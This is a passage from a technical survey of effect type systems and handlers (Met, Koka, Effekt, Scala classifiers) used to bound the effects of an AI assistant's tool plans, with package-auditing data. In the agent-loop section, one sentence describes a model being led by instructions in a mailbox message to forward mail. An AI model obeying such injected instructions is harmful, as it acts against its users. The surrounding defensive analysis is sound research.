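Met checks every expression in an effect context, which is the set of effects that the expression may perform. A plain arrow in a type means a function that may use the effects of the current context. An absolute modality, written `[E]`, replaces the context with `E` for the type that follows it. The type of `each` is

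`each : []((list<a>, a -> b) -> list<b>)`

The empty brackets mean that the checker examined the body of `each` in an empty context, so `each` performs no effects of its own. A plan whose context is `{infer}` can still use `each`. Both arrows in its type then belong to that context, so the callback may query a model.

The subtyping rule for Eff and Fram forbids giving a callback parameter more effects in this way, since the tool might pass the callback to code that allows fewer effects. Met prevents the tool from doing that. To pass `f` on as a pure function, the body of `each` would have to put it under the modality `[]`, which the checker rejects because `f` may use whatever context the tool is placed in.

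The modal type of `delay` is `[]((a -> b, a) -> (() -> b))`, with no capture set and no effect variable. A row system accepts the plan that ends with `return delay(invite, stranger)` even under the bound `{}`, but Met rejects it when the context is empty. In Met, `invite` has the type `[mail_send](address -> ())`, and the plan can use it as a plain function only if `mail_send` is in the context. The plan's author can still return a function that sends the mail, but its type must be `[mail_send](() -> ())`, where the label is visible.

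A second kind, the relative modality `<D>`, adds the effects in `D` to the current context. It suits tools that give their callback an effect and handle that effect themselves, as `preview` does with file writing.

The paper proves that Met can type every program of a row-based calculus in which each scope refers to only one effect variable. The designers consider this the most common case in practice. Other programs, such as those with the `fork` operation, still need effect variables, which an extension of Met provides. A prototype checks all the paper's examples, but it requires type annotations, and the designers left inference for polymorphic types to later work.

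### Koka and Effekt in one system

Tang and Lindley turned Met into a common framework, Met(X), where X determines how effects combine. They translated a core calculus of Koka into Met(X) using scoped rows for X, and System C using sets. The translations of the function types below leave out arguments that aren't functions. The effect variable `f*` stands for whatever effects the callback `f` uses.

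| Type | Translation |
|---|---|
| Koka: `A -> B ! E` | `[E](A -> B)` |
| Effekt, second-class: `(f : T) ⇒ B` | `∀ f*. <f*>([f*]T -> B)` |
| Effekt, boxed: `T at C` | `[C]T` |

A Koka function gets an absolute modality, so it can use only the effects in its type. A second-class Effekt function gets a relative modality, which keeps the context's effects and adds the callback's. Boxing the function changes this to an absolute modality like Koka's, with the capture set in place of the effect row.

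The original Effekt type does not have the ∀ shown in the second row. Effekt has an effect variable for each callback parameter, but the programmer sees it only when the parameter's name appears in a capture set.

The translation also shows that Koka and Effekt programs refer to effects differently. A Koka program performs an operation by its label, whereas in Effekt each handler creates a fresh capability that the program calls to perform the operation. To express these capabilities in Met, Tang and Lindley had to add locally scoped labels that the program generates afresh at run time.

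They proved that both translations preserve types and behaviour. They also translated an early version of Effekt without boxes, turning its second-class functions into ordinary first-class ones. From this they conclude that a language can have contextual effect polymorphism without restricting its functions. All the translations go into Met(X), so the results don't provide a way to convert Koka programs into Effekt or the reverse. They leave translations out of Met(X), and a translation of the calculus behind Scala's capture checking, to future work.

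### Classifiers for capabilities in Scala

Capture sets name individual capabilities, so they are a poor fit for a rule such as "this callback may not send anything". A library author can't list every capability a future plan might hold. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing notion of a kind of capability to Scala 3.

A classifier is a tag for capabilities. Each classifier has exactly one parent, so together they form a tree, and any module can add new ones. If `c` is a capability, `c.only[K]` stands for the part of what `c` can reach that belongs to the classifier `K` or its descendants, and `c.except[K]` stands for the rest. The same operators work on `any`, which covers all capabilities. In the mail assistant, one could write a safer `retry` like this:

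```
trait Outgoing extends Classifier, SharedCapability
trait MailOut  extends Classifier, Outgoing

def retry[T](n: Int)(f: () ->{any.except[Outgoing]} T): T
```

This `retry` accepts a callback that reads a file and rejects one that sends mail. The tree also helps with the weakness of `each_no_mail` in Links, which lets in newly added effects such as payments. `retry` excludes payments automatically if their author puts the new classifier under `Outgoing`, but otherwise lets them through.

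Two types from Scala's standard library led to the design. `Try` runs a piece of code and stores either its result or the exception it threw, and a later call to `get` throws the exception again. The stored value no longer needs the files that the code read, but it can still throw. Without classifiers, its type had to include either none of the code's capabilities, which was unsound, or all of them, which was imprecise. With `body.only[Control]`, the type keeps only the capabilities for exceptions and other jumps in control flow.

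`Future` runs code on another thread, where anything tied to the original thread would break, so its parameter has the capture set `{any.except[ThreadLocal]}`. `Control` is a child of `ThreadLocal`, so this also excludes exceptions.

Because the tree is open, the checker cannot treat the known classifiers as a complete list. If a type allows `Outgoing` but excludes `MailOut` and every other known child, the checker still treats the remainder as non-empty, because another module could add a child. Two classifiers on separate branches stay disjoint whatever is added to the tree. Modules can therefore be compiled separately, since a new classifier never invalidates the checker's earlier conclusions.

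Pham and colleagues proved the system safe in the proof assistant Lean 4 and built classifiers into Scala's capture checker. They also used the classifiers to express exclusion patterns that Lutze and colleagues had collected from open-source projects.

Since a capability has only one classifier, its author must decide how finely to divide it. If a single mailbox object can both read and send mail, then `except[Outgoing]` either forbids both or permits both, depending on where the object sits in the tree. To allow one without the other, the assistant would need two capabilities, just as it has separate labels for `mail_read` and `mail_send`.

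## Tools that handle some of their callback's effects

`each` passes on every effect of its callback. `preview` holds some of them back, so its row can be smaller than its callback's. In the version used from here on, `preview` records outgoing mail as well as file writes, and performs neither:

```
preview(f) =
  handle f() with
    return x          -> []
    write_file(p, t)  -> Write(p, t) :: resume(())
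    send_mail(a, t)   -> Mail(a, t) :: resume(())
```

The lines after `with` are the clauses of a handler. When `f` calls `write_file`, it pauses and the matching clause runs. `resume` is the rest of `f`, with the handler still around it, and `resume(())` continues `f` as if the write had succeeded. The call returns the list of later proposals, and `::` puts the current one in front. When `f` finishes, the `return` clause discards its result and returns the empty list.

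### The typing rule

Leijen's 2016 rule for handlers, in the notation of the mail assistant, covers a label `l` with an operation `op : s -> s' ! {l}`:

```
if    action  : t ! {l | r}
      done    : u ! r     given  x : t
      clause  : u ! r     given  y : s  and  resume : s' -> u ! r

then  handle action with
        return x -> done
        op(y)    -> clause
      : u ! r
```

The action may perform `l`, but the whole expression has only the row `r`. The clauses must also have the row `r`, so `r` includes any effects they perform.

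The handler needs a clause for every operation of the label. If somebody adds a `delete_file` operation under `file_write`, the checker rejects `preview` until it has a clause for deletions. Without this condition, the checker would remove `file_write` from the row even though the callback could still delete real files.

Leijen's rule removes one label at a time. Frank lets a handler cover several, and `preview` needs that for its two:

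`preview : ∀ a e. (() -> a ! {file_write, mail_send | e}) -> list<proposal> ! e`

To type `preview(save_digest)`, the checker opens the plan's row to `{mail_read, infer, file_write | e1}` and unifies it with `{file_write, mail_send | e}`. It finds `file_write` and takes it out. The search for `mail_send` reaches the tail, so `e1` becomes `{mail_send | e2}`. What remains is `{mail_read, infer | e2}`, and `e` stands for this row. After closing it, the checker reports

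`preview(save_digest) : list<proposal> ! {mail_read, infer}`

The bound `{mail_read, infer}` rules out `save_digest` itself but allows its preview. The preview's two remaining effects still happen when it runs, so it reads the mailbox and sends the text of every message to a model.

Handling can also make a row longer. Consider a tool that asks before each write:

```
confirm_writes(f) =
  handle f() with
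    return x          -> x
    write_file(p, t)  ->
      if ask_user("Write " + p + "?"): write_file(p, t)
      resume(())
```

The clause runs outside the handler, so its own call to `write_file` actually writes the file. With effect sets, the result is `(A − L) ∪ H`, where `A` contains the action's effects, `L` contains the labels the handler removes, and `H` contains the effects of the handler's clauses. For `save_digest`, this gives `{mail_read, infer, file_write, ask}`, which has one more label than the plan has without the safety check.

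A clause can also end the callback by not calling `resume`, or it can call `resume` twice. Leijen's coin-flip handler continues the program once with each outcome and joins the lists of results. The same approach would show what a plan does after either answer to `ask_user`. But the rest of the plan would run twice, including any `send_mail` call that no handler intercepts, even though the row is the same as for a single run.

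Only a handler can remove a label like `file_write` from a row, so a reader need only check the handler clauses in `preview` to see why the label is missing from the row of `preview(save_digest)`.

### When a tool intercepts the wrong effect

Some tools use an effect internally and handle it themselves. Suppose the assistant has an eighth label, `fail`, whose operation `fail()` abandons the current piece of work. This `retry` fetches text and treats an empty result as a failed attempt:

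```
attempt(f) =
  result = f()
  if result == "" then fail() else result

retry(n, f) =
  if n == 0 then ""
  else handle attempt(f) with
         return x -> x
         fail()   -> retry(n - 1, f)
```

Its author considers `fail` a private matter between `attempt` and `retry`, and would like the type

`retry : ∀ e. (int, () -> text ! e) -> text ! e`

A checker based on effect sets can accept this because `attempt(f)` has the effects `{fail} ∪ e`, the handler deals with `fail`, and the remaining effects are all in `e`.

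Somebody else writes a plan that opens a link from a mail, but only if the user agrees. A refusal should end the plan:

```
ask_then_fetch() =
  if ask_user("Open this link?") then fetch_page(link)
  else fail()

plan open_link():
  handle retry(3, ask_then_fetch) with
    return x -> x
    fail()   -> "The user said no"
```

With the usual behaviour of handlers, a run goes like this:

1. The plan installs its handler for `fail` and calls `retry`, which installs another one inside it.
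2. The callback asks the question. The user says no, and the callback calls `fail()`.
3. The language runtime looks for the nearest handler for `fail` around the call. It finds the one in `retry`.
4. `retry` treats the refusal as an empty page and runs the callback again, so the user sees the same question.
5. If the user now says yes, perhaps believing that the first click didn't register, the page is fetched. After three refusals, `retry` returns an empty text, and the plan's own handler never runs.

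This is accidental handling. The types don't give it away: `e` is `{ask, net, fail}`, the call to `retry` has the same row, and the plan's handler removes `fail`, which leaves

`open_link : () -> text ! {ask, net}`

If the refusal had reached the plan's handler, the row would be exactly the same.

Koka's checker is stricter with `retry`. As with `confirm_each`, the callback's row has to include the tool's own label:

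`retry : ∀ e. (int, () -> text ! {fail | e}) -> text ! e`

A careful reader can see from this type that `retry` handles the callback's failures. But the row of `open_link` is still `{ask, net}`, so a harness that only compares the plan's row with a bound won't detect anything.

Zhang and Myers give two functions with identical types that count the elements of a tree that pass a test. One counts `yield` operations from an iterator, and the other recurses over the tree. Suppose the test also yields every element it examines, intending an outer handler to receive them. On a tree of ten elements of which four pass, the recursive version returns 4 and the outer handler receives all ten elements. The iterator version returns 14 and the outer handler receives none, because the function counts the test's yields as its own. Neither version crashes, so an ordinary soundness theorem does not distinguish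 them.

The damage can be worse if the two uses of an operation have different types. *Modal Effect Types* describes a handler that collects yielded integers in a list. If its type didn't reflect the handling, a callback could yield a string, which would end up in the list of integers.

### Four remedies

In each of these designs, the refusal in `open_link` can get past `retry`:

| Remedy | What the programmer adds | What the types show | Guarantee |
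|---|---|---|---|
| Mask (Koka) | `mask<fail>{ f() }` in `attempt` | the callback's row is `e`, without `fail` | the callback's `fail` skips one handler |
| Adaptor (Frank) | `<Fail>` before the call to `f` in `attempt` | which effects a tool handles in its argument, here none | a tool handles only what its type lists |
| Tunnelling | nothing | the callback's row is `e`, without `fail` | a tool can't intercept the effects that `e` stands for |
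| Named handlers (Effekt) | a call to the plan's own handler in the callback | which handler the callback uses | each call reaches the handler that it names |

### Skipping a handler

Koka's `mask` function, formerly called `inject`, skips the nearest handler. In `attempt`, the callback has the row `e` and the masked call has the row `{fail | e}`, which is the row the handler in `retry` requires. `retry` therefore has the type its author intended. For `ask_then_fetch`, the row inside both handlers contains `fail` twice, once for the handler in `retry` and once for the handler in the plan. If `retry` is declared with the intended type but written without `mask`, the checker rejects it.

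In 2018, Biernacki and colleagues published a theorem about callbacks that a polymorphic function can't tell apart, for a language with an operator of this kind. Zhang and Myers object that the approach needs extra annotations and restricts how programmers can use subeffecting.

Xie and colleagues consider masks suitable for hiding a tool's internal effects but not for choosing among handlers. In their example, an outer handler returns 2 for `ask()` and an inner one returns 1. Two calls add up to 2, and masking one of them raises the sum to 3. But the programmer has to know how many handlers surround the call, and in what order. If somebody inserts a third handler between the two, that handler receives the masked call.

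*Doo bee doo bee doo* (Convent, Lindley and colleagues, 2020) generalises masks to adaptors, which can also swap or duplicate the instances of an effect. Its example combines two handlers into one that should handle only input. `receives` feeds the items of a list to a program that asks for input, and aborts when the list runs out. `maybe` turns an abort into the value `nothing`. If the two are simply applied one after the other, `maybe` also catches the program's own aborts, so a program that reads a number and then aborts produces `nothing`, even though its abort was meant for code further out. Frank's type shows the problem, since the argument carries the mark `<Receive S, Abort>`. Putting the adaptor `<Abort>` in front of the program reduces the mark to `<Receive S>` and lets the program's own abort reach the outer code.

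Swapping and duplication help when two failures mean different things. In another example, one function parses a number and a second takes its square root, and either can abort. If the combined function keeps two separate instances of `Abort`, its user can return `nothing` for the input "abc" and 0 for "-16". A user who doesn't care about the difference can merge the two instances with a duplicating adaptor, so that one handler catches both.

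Adaptors can also appear in types, which solves a problem with tools like `confirm_writes`. The tool handles `file_write` and performs it as well, so the handler rule gives its callback a doubled label:

`confirm_writes : ∀ a e. (() -> a ! {file_write, file_write, ask | e}) -> a ! {file_write, ask | e}`

Each further layer of such a tool adds another copy of the effect. Convent and colleagues show this with a handler that adds one to every number a program reads. Without adaptors, a function that applies the handler `n` times would need an unbounded number of copies, so it can't be defined in Frank. An adaptor in the argument's type removes the old copy before the handler adds its own, so one copy is enough for any `n`.

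### Choosing the handler in advance

The remedies so far keep the runtime's search for the nearest handler but change where it stops. Zhang and Myers instead have the compiler choose the handler from the program text. The compiler rewrites `ask_then_fetch` to take a handler `h` as a hidden parameter and call `h.fail()`. Where the plan passes the function to `retry`, the nearest handler in the surrounding text is the plan's own, so the compiler fills in that one. The same process sends the `fail()` in `attempt` to the handler in `retry`. At run time, the refusal tunnels through `retry` to the plan's handler without being caught on the way.

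The programmer's code doesn't change. Zhang and Myers proved in Coq that effect-polymorphic functions in their core language hide their internal effects, and used the same method to prove programs equivalent.

A function with a built-in handler can be stored, but it must not be used after that handler's `handle` block ends. If a plan stored `ask_then_fetch` with its handler filled in and called it after the block, the handler would no longer be there to receive the refusal. The paper's type system therefore puts the particular handler in the function's row, where a conventional row would have just `fail`, and rejects the late call. The paper doesn't explore how to implement the design, but says existing techniques should carry over.

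With named handlers, the programmer chooses which handler receives the call. In System C, the core of Effekt, the plan's handler would introduce a capability, say `cancel`, and the callback would call `cancel()` where it now calls `fail()`. Tang and Lindley explain that no other handler can match the call, because each handler has its own fresh label at run time. The types are also more informative, because the callback's capability set contains `cancel` and so shows which handler receives the refusal.

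Koka also has named handlers, whose names are ordinary values. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a program opens two files and passes the two handler names as a pair to a function that reads a line from each. With unnamed handlers, both reads would return the first line of the second file. As with tunnelling, a name can outlive its handler. One version of Koka's named handlers prevents this with a scope variable in the label, as `h` did for `with_folder`. Another version has simpler types, but using a name after its handler has ended raises an exception at run time.

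In *Abstracting Algebraic Effects* (2019), Biernacki, Piróg and colleagues keep the dynamic search for a handler but let a module declare local effects or effects whose identity it hides. The type system controls coercions that stop the search from breaking this abstraction.

Tunnelling looks like the best default for tools that an agent's plans will use, because it doesn't depend on the tool's author remembering anything. A refusal is a good test case for any harness that has both retries and approval prompts, since the retry code may treat a refusal as an ordinary failure if both have the same generic label.

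### What a handler absorbs

None of these remedies affects what happens when a tool handles an effect on purpose. Let a plan send an invitation to every address in a list:

`preview(() -> each(addresses, invite)) : list<proposal> ! {}`

The row is empty whether the list contains one colleague or five hundred strangers, which is correct because no mail goes out. After handling, a small row means little escapes from the expression, but the callback may have attempted a lot.

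With `preview`, the caller at least gets the list of proposals. A tool that silently drops mail could have the type

`mute : ∀ a e. (() -> a ! {mail_send | e}) -> a ! e`

The result of `mute` doesn't show whether the callback tried to send anything, unless the harness also records absorbed requests. If the Codex reviewer had run inside a similar handler for file writes, its row could have been `{file_read, infer}` even while it tried to save an image in every review.

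Checking the row after handling is enough when the bound is meant only to keep mail from going out, but not when deciding whether to trust the plan with fewer restrictions. A harness that previews a plan and then runs it for real has to check the plan's own row, which includes `file_write` and `mail_send`.

Even the list of proposals may differ from what the plan would do in a real run. `preview` reports a successful write to the callback, but it doesn't handle `read_file`. If a plan writes a draft, reads it back and mails the contents, it will read the old version of the file, or find no file, and the proposed mail will differ from the one a real run would send.

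## How inferred rows lose precision as tools are combined

The assistant's seven basic tools have one label each, and the checker infers exact rows for short plans such as `save_digest`. Rows for longer programs tend to be less exact. In *Inferring Algebraic Effects*, which describes inference for Eff, Pretnar (2013) complains that effects "tend to pile up" until the programmer faces a list of every effect there is.

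A better checker can remove only the spurious labels from such a list. Other labels are accurate but describe effects that occur in runs other than the current one, and removing those requires changing the program.

### Branches

A conditional adds the labels of both branches. If the condition depends on the mailbox or on a user's answer, each label usually belongs to some run, as `file_write` does in `digest`. But a plan can also settle the condition in advance:

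```
get_notes(online) =
  if online then fetch_page(notes_url) else read_file("notes.txt")

plan read_notes():
  return get_notes(false)
```

Both `get_notes` and `read_notes` have the row `{net, file_read}`. The `net` label is accurate for `get_notes`, but `read_notes` never goes online. *Caveats*, a page in the documentation for Google's Capslock, describes the same kind of false alarm. Capslock lists what Go packages can do. If a function reads a file only when its argument is true, Capslock reports file access even for callers that always pass false. The developer can avoid the spurious `net` label by splitting `get_notes` into two tools.

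An inferred row can include effects that the data rules out. Pretnar's function `tail` raises an exception if its list is empty, so the type of `tail [1; 2; 3]` includes that exception even though the list has three items. A row can also include effects that the order of calls rules out. If a plan always calls `fail()` before it reaches a call to `send_mail`, its row still contains `mail_send`.

A branch can also stop a handler from removing a label. Suppose the assistant has two mail accounts with the labels `work_send` and `home_send`. A plan picks one account by a condition, sends a note from it, and handles sends from that same account. The handler catches every send, so neither label belongs in the row. But the checker can determine only that the account is one of the two, so it has to keep both labels. Pretnar explains this problem for exceptions.

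### Callbacks that share a row variable

A Koka row has space for one variable, so two callbacks that a tool runs must share it. This costs precision only if the tool also returns one of them:

```
start(notify, work) =
  notify()
  work("test")
  return work
```

Koka infers

`start : ∀ e. (() -> () ! e, text -> text ! e) -> (text -> text ! e) ! e`

With effect sets, the type can keep the callbacks apart:

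`start : ∀ e1 e2. (() -> () ! e1, text -> text ! e2) -> (text -> text ! e2) ! (e1 ∪ e2)`

Let `notify` be a function that mails the team, and let `work` be `summarise`. Koka gives the returned function the row `{mail_send, infer}`, but that function is just `summarise`, so `mail_send` is spurious. The `mail_send` in the row of the plan that called `start` is accurate, because `start` did mail the team. If a second plan with the bound `{infer}` receives the returned function, the checker rejects that plan because of `mail_send`, even though only the first plan could send mail.

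### Tools in one list

All items of a list have the same type. Let `tidy` be a pure function that strips signatures from a message:

`cleaners = [tidy, summarise]`

The items have the type `text -> text ! {infer}` in both Koka and the languages with effect sets. If a plan calls every item, the label `infer` is accurate. If the user picks the item, the label is accurate for some runs. If the plan only calls the first item, `tidy`, the label is spurious. A record with one named field per tool would keep the two types separate, but `each` can't loop over a record.

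A conditional that returns one of two functions works like a list of two functions. In an example from University of Iowa lecture notes, one branch returns a function that reads a stored number and the other returns a function that changes it. The branches have a common type only if the checker is allowed to add effects to both.

It is reasonable for a function taken out of a list to have a broad type. In a row system, though, the list can also change the type of a function that the program never takes out of it. This tool receives a callback `g`, puts it in a list with `send_mail`, and returns `g`:

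```
register(g) =
  tools = [g, send_mail]
  return g
```

Koka's checker proceeds like this:

1. `g` is a parameter, so it keeps one type throughout the body: `(address, text) -> () ! e`.
2. `send_mail` is a named function, so the checker opens its row to `{mail_send | e1}`.
3. The items of the list need equal types, so `e` becomes `{mail_send | e1}`.
4. The last line returns `g`, whose row is still `e`, and `e` now contains `mail_send`.

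The result is

`register : ∀ e. ((address, text) -> () ! {mail_send | e}) -> ((address, text) -> () ! {mail_send | e}) ! {}`

Suppose a plan calls `register(save_draft)`, where `save_draft(a, t)` ignores the address and writes the text to a file. The plan gets `save_draft` back with the row `{file_write, mail_send}`, even though nothing has called `send_mail` and `register` has discarded the list. If the plan then uses the returned function under the bound `{file_write}`, the checker rejects the plan because of the spurious `mail_send` label.

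With subtyping, the checker creates a separate variable `l` for the effects of the list's items and records two inclusions, `e ⊆ l` and `{mail_send} ⊆ l`. The second makes `l` larger and leaves `e` alone, so `register` gets the exact type:

`register : ∀ e. ((address, text) -> () ! e) -> ((address, text) -> () ! e) ! {}`

Researchers call the problem in the row version "poisoning", and it is why Karachalias and colleagues ruled out rows for Eff. Koka avoids many such cases by opening the row of every named function. If `register` mentioned `save_draft` by name in both places, each mention would get its own row, and the returned function would have only `file_write`. Poisoning therefore mainly affects parameters, which are common in tool code that accepts callbacks.

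A Koka programmer can fix `register` by hand, but has to wrap `g` in a function that calls it inside `mask<mail_send>`. This gives the wrapper the row `{mail_send | e}` and leaves `g` unchanged. However, any mail that `g` itself sends through the wrapper skips the nearest mail handler. The plain wrapper `(a, t) -> g(a, t)` doesn't work in Koka because it has the same row as its body, `e`. It is enough in Flix, which lets a newly created function have more effects than its body.

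In *Structural Subtyping as Parametric Polymorphism*, Tang and McKinna (2023) proved that row variables and presence markers like those in Links can encode several restricted forms of subtyping for records and variants (values that take one of several labelled forms), but not full subtyping. Their result isn't about effect rows, but it suggests that the two types of `register` differ in more than notation.

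### A callback with one type inside the function that receives it

Subtyping doesn't cure every case of poisoning. The next function receives a tool `f` that itself takes an action, and uses `f` on two different actions:

```
prepare(f) =
  f(() -> fetch_page(link))
  return () -> f(() -> read_file("notes.txt"))
```

Let `f` be `retry3`, which runs an action up to three times and has exactly the action's effects. The call to `prepare` then performs `net`, and the function it returns performs `file_read`. But `f` has only one type inside the body, so its parameter must allow both actions, and its type becomes

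`f : (() -> text ! {net, file_read}) -> text ! {net, file_read}`

The returned function therefore has the spurious label `net`, and the call to `prepare` has the spurious label `file_read`. Effect sets produce the same labels as rows here.

Holdermans and Hage (2010), in *Polyvariant Flow Analysis with Higher-ranked Polymorphic Types and Higher-order Effect Operators*, explain the problem with a smaller function. They track where Boolean values come from, but the method carries over to effects. Each constant has a number for the place that created it:

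`h(f) = if f(false₁) then f(true₂) else false₃`

If `f` is the identity function, the value `false₁` only decides which branch runs, so `h` never returns it. A checker that gives `f` one type must treat anything passed to `f` at one call as a possible result of the other. This poisoning adds 1 to the possible sources of the result, which the checker reports as `{1, 2, 3}`. If the type of `f` can differ between the two calls, the checker reports `{2, 3}`. The branch still adds 2, which is impossible because `f(false₁)` is false and the first branch never runs.

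### Recursion

Recursion by itself adds no ordinary labels. Because a recursive function calls itself, its row has to include its own row, and the smallest row that satisfies this contains only the labels from one pass through the body. A plan that reads mail, queries a model and starts again has the row `{mail_read, infer}` however often it repeats.

Precision suffers when a recursive call passes on a different callback:

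```
settle(n, f) =
  if n > 0: settle(n - 1, summarise)
  return f
```

While the checker examines the body of `settle`, it usually gives `settle` a single type, just as it does a parameter. The inner call needs a type that accepts `summarise`, so the row of `f` must include `infer`, and the function that `settle` returns has this label even if it is `tidy`. This spurious label appears with effect sets as well as with rows. Polymorphic recursion avoids it by letting each recursive call choose its own effects. Holdermans and Hage point out that unrestricted polymorphic recursion makes type inference undecidable, but that a version restricted to the annotations on types has proved workable.

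Koka's `div` label marks a function that may run forever, and the compiler gives it to a recursive function unless it can establish that the recursion ends. According to Leijen, it usually does this by showing that each recursive call works on a smaller piece of a data structure, such as the rest of a list. Leijen calls the analysis limited and fragile, though good enough in practice. It would accept `each`, but the `retry` of the previous section would get `div` because it counts down an integer. The label is accurate for `retry` itself, because `retry(-1, f)` never reaches zero and runs forever if every attempt fails. But a plan that calls `retry(3, f)` with a callback that always finishes also gets `div` from that call, even though the call always finishes.

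### Broad aliases

An alias is a name for several labels. Koka's `io`, as Leijen defined it in 2014, covers creating, reading and changing memory cells in a global heap, throwing exceptions, running forever, and giving different results on different runs. The function `print` has the effect `io`, so a function that only prints a greeting has all these labels, and a reader can't tell from its effect that it doesn't also generate random numbers or loop forever.

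An alias does no damage when it abbreviates what a function does. It becomes a source of spurious labels when a developer writes it on a function that does less. Suppose `outside` stands for `{mail_read, mail_send, file_read, file_write, net}`, and somebody declares

`backup : () -> () ! outside`

for a function that copies one file. Every plan that calls `backup` now has three spurious labels. The checker can't remove them, because for callers it relies on the declared type. Coarse declarations by tool authors have the same consequence.

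### A model that chooses the tool

Most agents don't run a fixed plan. The harness keeps its tools in a registry, which maps names to functions, and a model picks one at each step:

```
agent_loop(goal):
  history = []
  repeat:
    step = choose(goal, history)
    if is_answer(step): return step
    history = history + [call(registry, step)]
```

`choose` queries a model, and `call` looks up the tool and runs it. Since the registry is a kind of list, all of its items have one row. With all seven basic tools in it, this row and the row of `agent_loop` are both

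`{mail_read, mail_send, file_read, file_write, net, ask, infer}`

`save_digest` has only the effects `{mail_read, infer, file_write}`. If a user asks the agent for a digest, the loop may well call the same tools in the same order as the plan. Even then, the plan satisfies a bound that forbids sending mail, but the loop does not.

Each of the seven labels stands for an effect that could occur. The set A covers every answer a model might give, including the choice of `send_mail`, perhaps because a message in the mailbox contained instructions to forward it. Better inference cannot shorten the row of `agent_loop`, because the program allows all of these effects. The plan has a shorter row because its author made the choices before the check.

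In Tan and colleagues' ETAS, a developer declares each agent with a list of the tools its model may call, and the harness checks every call the model proposes against this list before running it. In their example, a reviewer agent has one tool, which reads source files, so its row contains only the label for reading the repository, even though a model still chooses what to read and when. An agent loop's row is imprecise more because of the size of its tool registry than because a model is in the loop.

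### How fast the union grows

A registry's row fills quickly as tools are added. Suppose each of `k` tools independently carries each label with probability 0.2. A given label is missing from the union only if every tool lacks it, which has probability 0.8^k. The expected share of labels in the union is therefore 1 − 0.8^k.

| Tools in the registry | Share of labels in the union | Of seven labels | Chance that one forbidden label is absent |
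|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 3.4 | 51% |
| 10 | 89% | 6.2 | 11% |
| 20 | 99% | 6.9 | 1% |

A run that calls three different tools uses about 49% of the labels, whether the registry has three tools or twenty. Adding tools therefore enlarges the row but doesn't change how many labels a typical run uses. The last column shows what a user would notice. With twenty tools, a bound that forbids a single label accepts the loop in about 1% of cases.

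The numbers are illustrative, and real tools don't get their labels at random. Every basic tool in the assistant has its own label, so seven tools fill the row completely, whereas the formula gives 79%. A registry of twenty file-editing tools might have only two labels in total.

### Measurements from package auditing

Tools that audit software packages also have to add up effects through many layers of code, and researchers have run them on real programs. These tools work on languages whose types don't record effects, so they search the code for calls to dangerous library functions and trace which functions call which.

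*Auditing Rust Crates Effectively* (Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues, 2026) presents Cargo Scan, which does this for Rust. Among the 10,000 most downloaded Rust packages, it found no effects in 3,434 and fewer than ten places with an effect in another 2,778. About 85% of all effects were in about 3% of the packages. If agent tools are similar, the calculation above is wrong to assume independence, and a plan could keep a short row by avoiding the few tools with many effects. The survey looked at each package separately, so a package counted as having no effects may still call one that has them.

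Such inherited effects are common. McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that 9% of Go packages depend, directly or through other packages, on code that uses `os/exec`, the library for starting other programs. Capslock can't determine what those programs do, so it reports starting one as a separate capability. Anyone checking a bound therefore has to treat a package with that capability as if it had every label. But fewer than 2% of version updates add a capability, so a bound that fits a package today will probably fit its next version.

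Cargo Scan has no effect variables. It counts the creation of a callback as an effect, which a person then reviews. If it instead counted a callback's possible effects where library functions call it, `map` and `filter` would count as dangerous everywhere, much as `each_any` has all seven labels. Zoghbi and colleagues say that counting creation avoids many false alarms, because many callbacks in Rust are pure. But a package can then have an entry in the report merely for creating a harmless function, and these entries are among the most widespread that they found.

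Capslock has a version of the registry problem. When a Go program calls a method through an interface, the code that runs depends on the value's type at that moment. According to Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do*, the tool traces calls using variable type analysis, which works out what types of value can reach each variable. Google says the result may include types that never occur in the call chain Capslock reports.

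Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025), in *GoLeash*, compared the packages that Capslock analysed in five large Go programs with the packages that a test workload exercised:

| Program | Packages analysed by Capslock | Of these, not exercised | Exercised but missed by Capslock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 880 | 721 (82%) | 282 |
| etcd | 53 | 27 (51%) | 36 |
| CoreDNS | 118 | 104 (88%) | 6 |
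| frp | 77 | 46 (60%) | 16 |
| geth | 216 | 158 (73%) | 25 |

At least half of the packages the static tool analyzed, and usually more, played no part in the run. The figures count packages rather than labels, and a different workload might use some of the idle packages, so the figures don't measure how much of the excess is spurious. The last column shows packages the tool missed, so a short report isn't necessarily a precise one. Cesarano and colleagues attribute the missed packages mostly to code the program reaches through reflection or plugins.

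Cargo Scan can miss effects too. *Crustify* (2026) compares it with a new tool on two Rust libraries that wrap C code. In one library, Cargo Scan found 55 uses of raw pointers and the new tool found 443. In the other, they found 215 and 291. If a package's settings don't state its version literally, Cargo Scan reports no effects and exits as if it had succeeded. A type system that is sound for the whole language can't fail in this way, but it has to handle the awkward parts of the language.

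Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, produced Capslock data for Rust programs both by static analysis and by watching them run. It describes the same trade-off, in that watching a program gives no false alarms but covers only the paths the run takes.

For agent programs, Tan and colleagues report that ETAS enforced its bounds with zero mismatches in compiler tests and coding-agent scenarios. This result concerns whether the compiler catches violations, not how many labels in a row are spurious. A developer can roughly estimate the number of spurious labels by logging the effects each run performs and counting the labels in the inferred row that never appear in the logs. This count is an upper limit, since a rare run may still perform some of those effects.

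### Remedies and their costs

| Cause | Extra labels | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | spurious, or from other runs | splitting the tool |
| Shared row variable | spurious | separate variables |
| Tools in one list | spurious, or from other runs | subtyping for functions used outside the list, a record for those inside |
| One type for a callback | spurious | effect operators |
| Recursion | spurious | polymorphic recursion |
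| Broad alias | spurious | a narrower declaration |
| Choice by a model | from other runs | a smaller registry, or a check of each plan |

**Subtyping** gives the exact type for `register`. Its main drawback is complexity, since types may have to carry inclusions. *Polymorphic Subtyping for Effect Analysis* reports in its abstract that combining polymorphism, subtyping and effects "has proved remarkably difficult". Adding effects in the straightforward way made systems with polymorphism and subtyping unsound, and adding subtyping to systems with polymorphism and effects left them without an inference algorithm. The paper gives a combination that works for Concurrent ML, and Eff and Fram have since combined the three in other ways. Pretnar discards constraints that no longer matter, and also hides some of the remaining information when displaying a type. The shorter display suits a programmer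 who wants an overview, but a harness should compare the bound with the full type, which Pretnar's checker keeps internally.

**Separate variables** require a language that allows `e1 ∪ e2`, such as Eff or Flix. Pretnar's type for `compose`, which chains two functions, has one effect variable for each function and the union of those variables on the result. In Koka, the tool's author can sometimes avoid the problem by not returning a callback that the tool has also run. For example, `start` doesn't need to return `summarise`, because the caller already has it.

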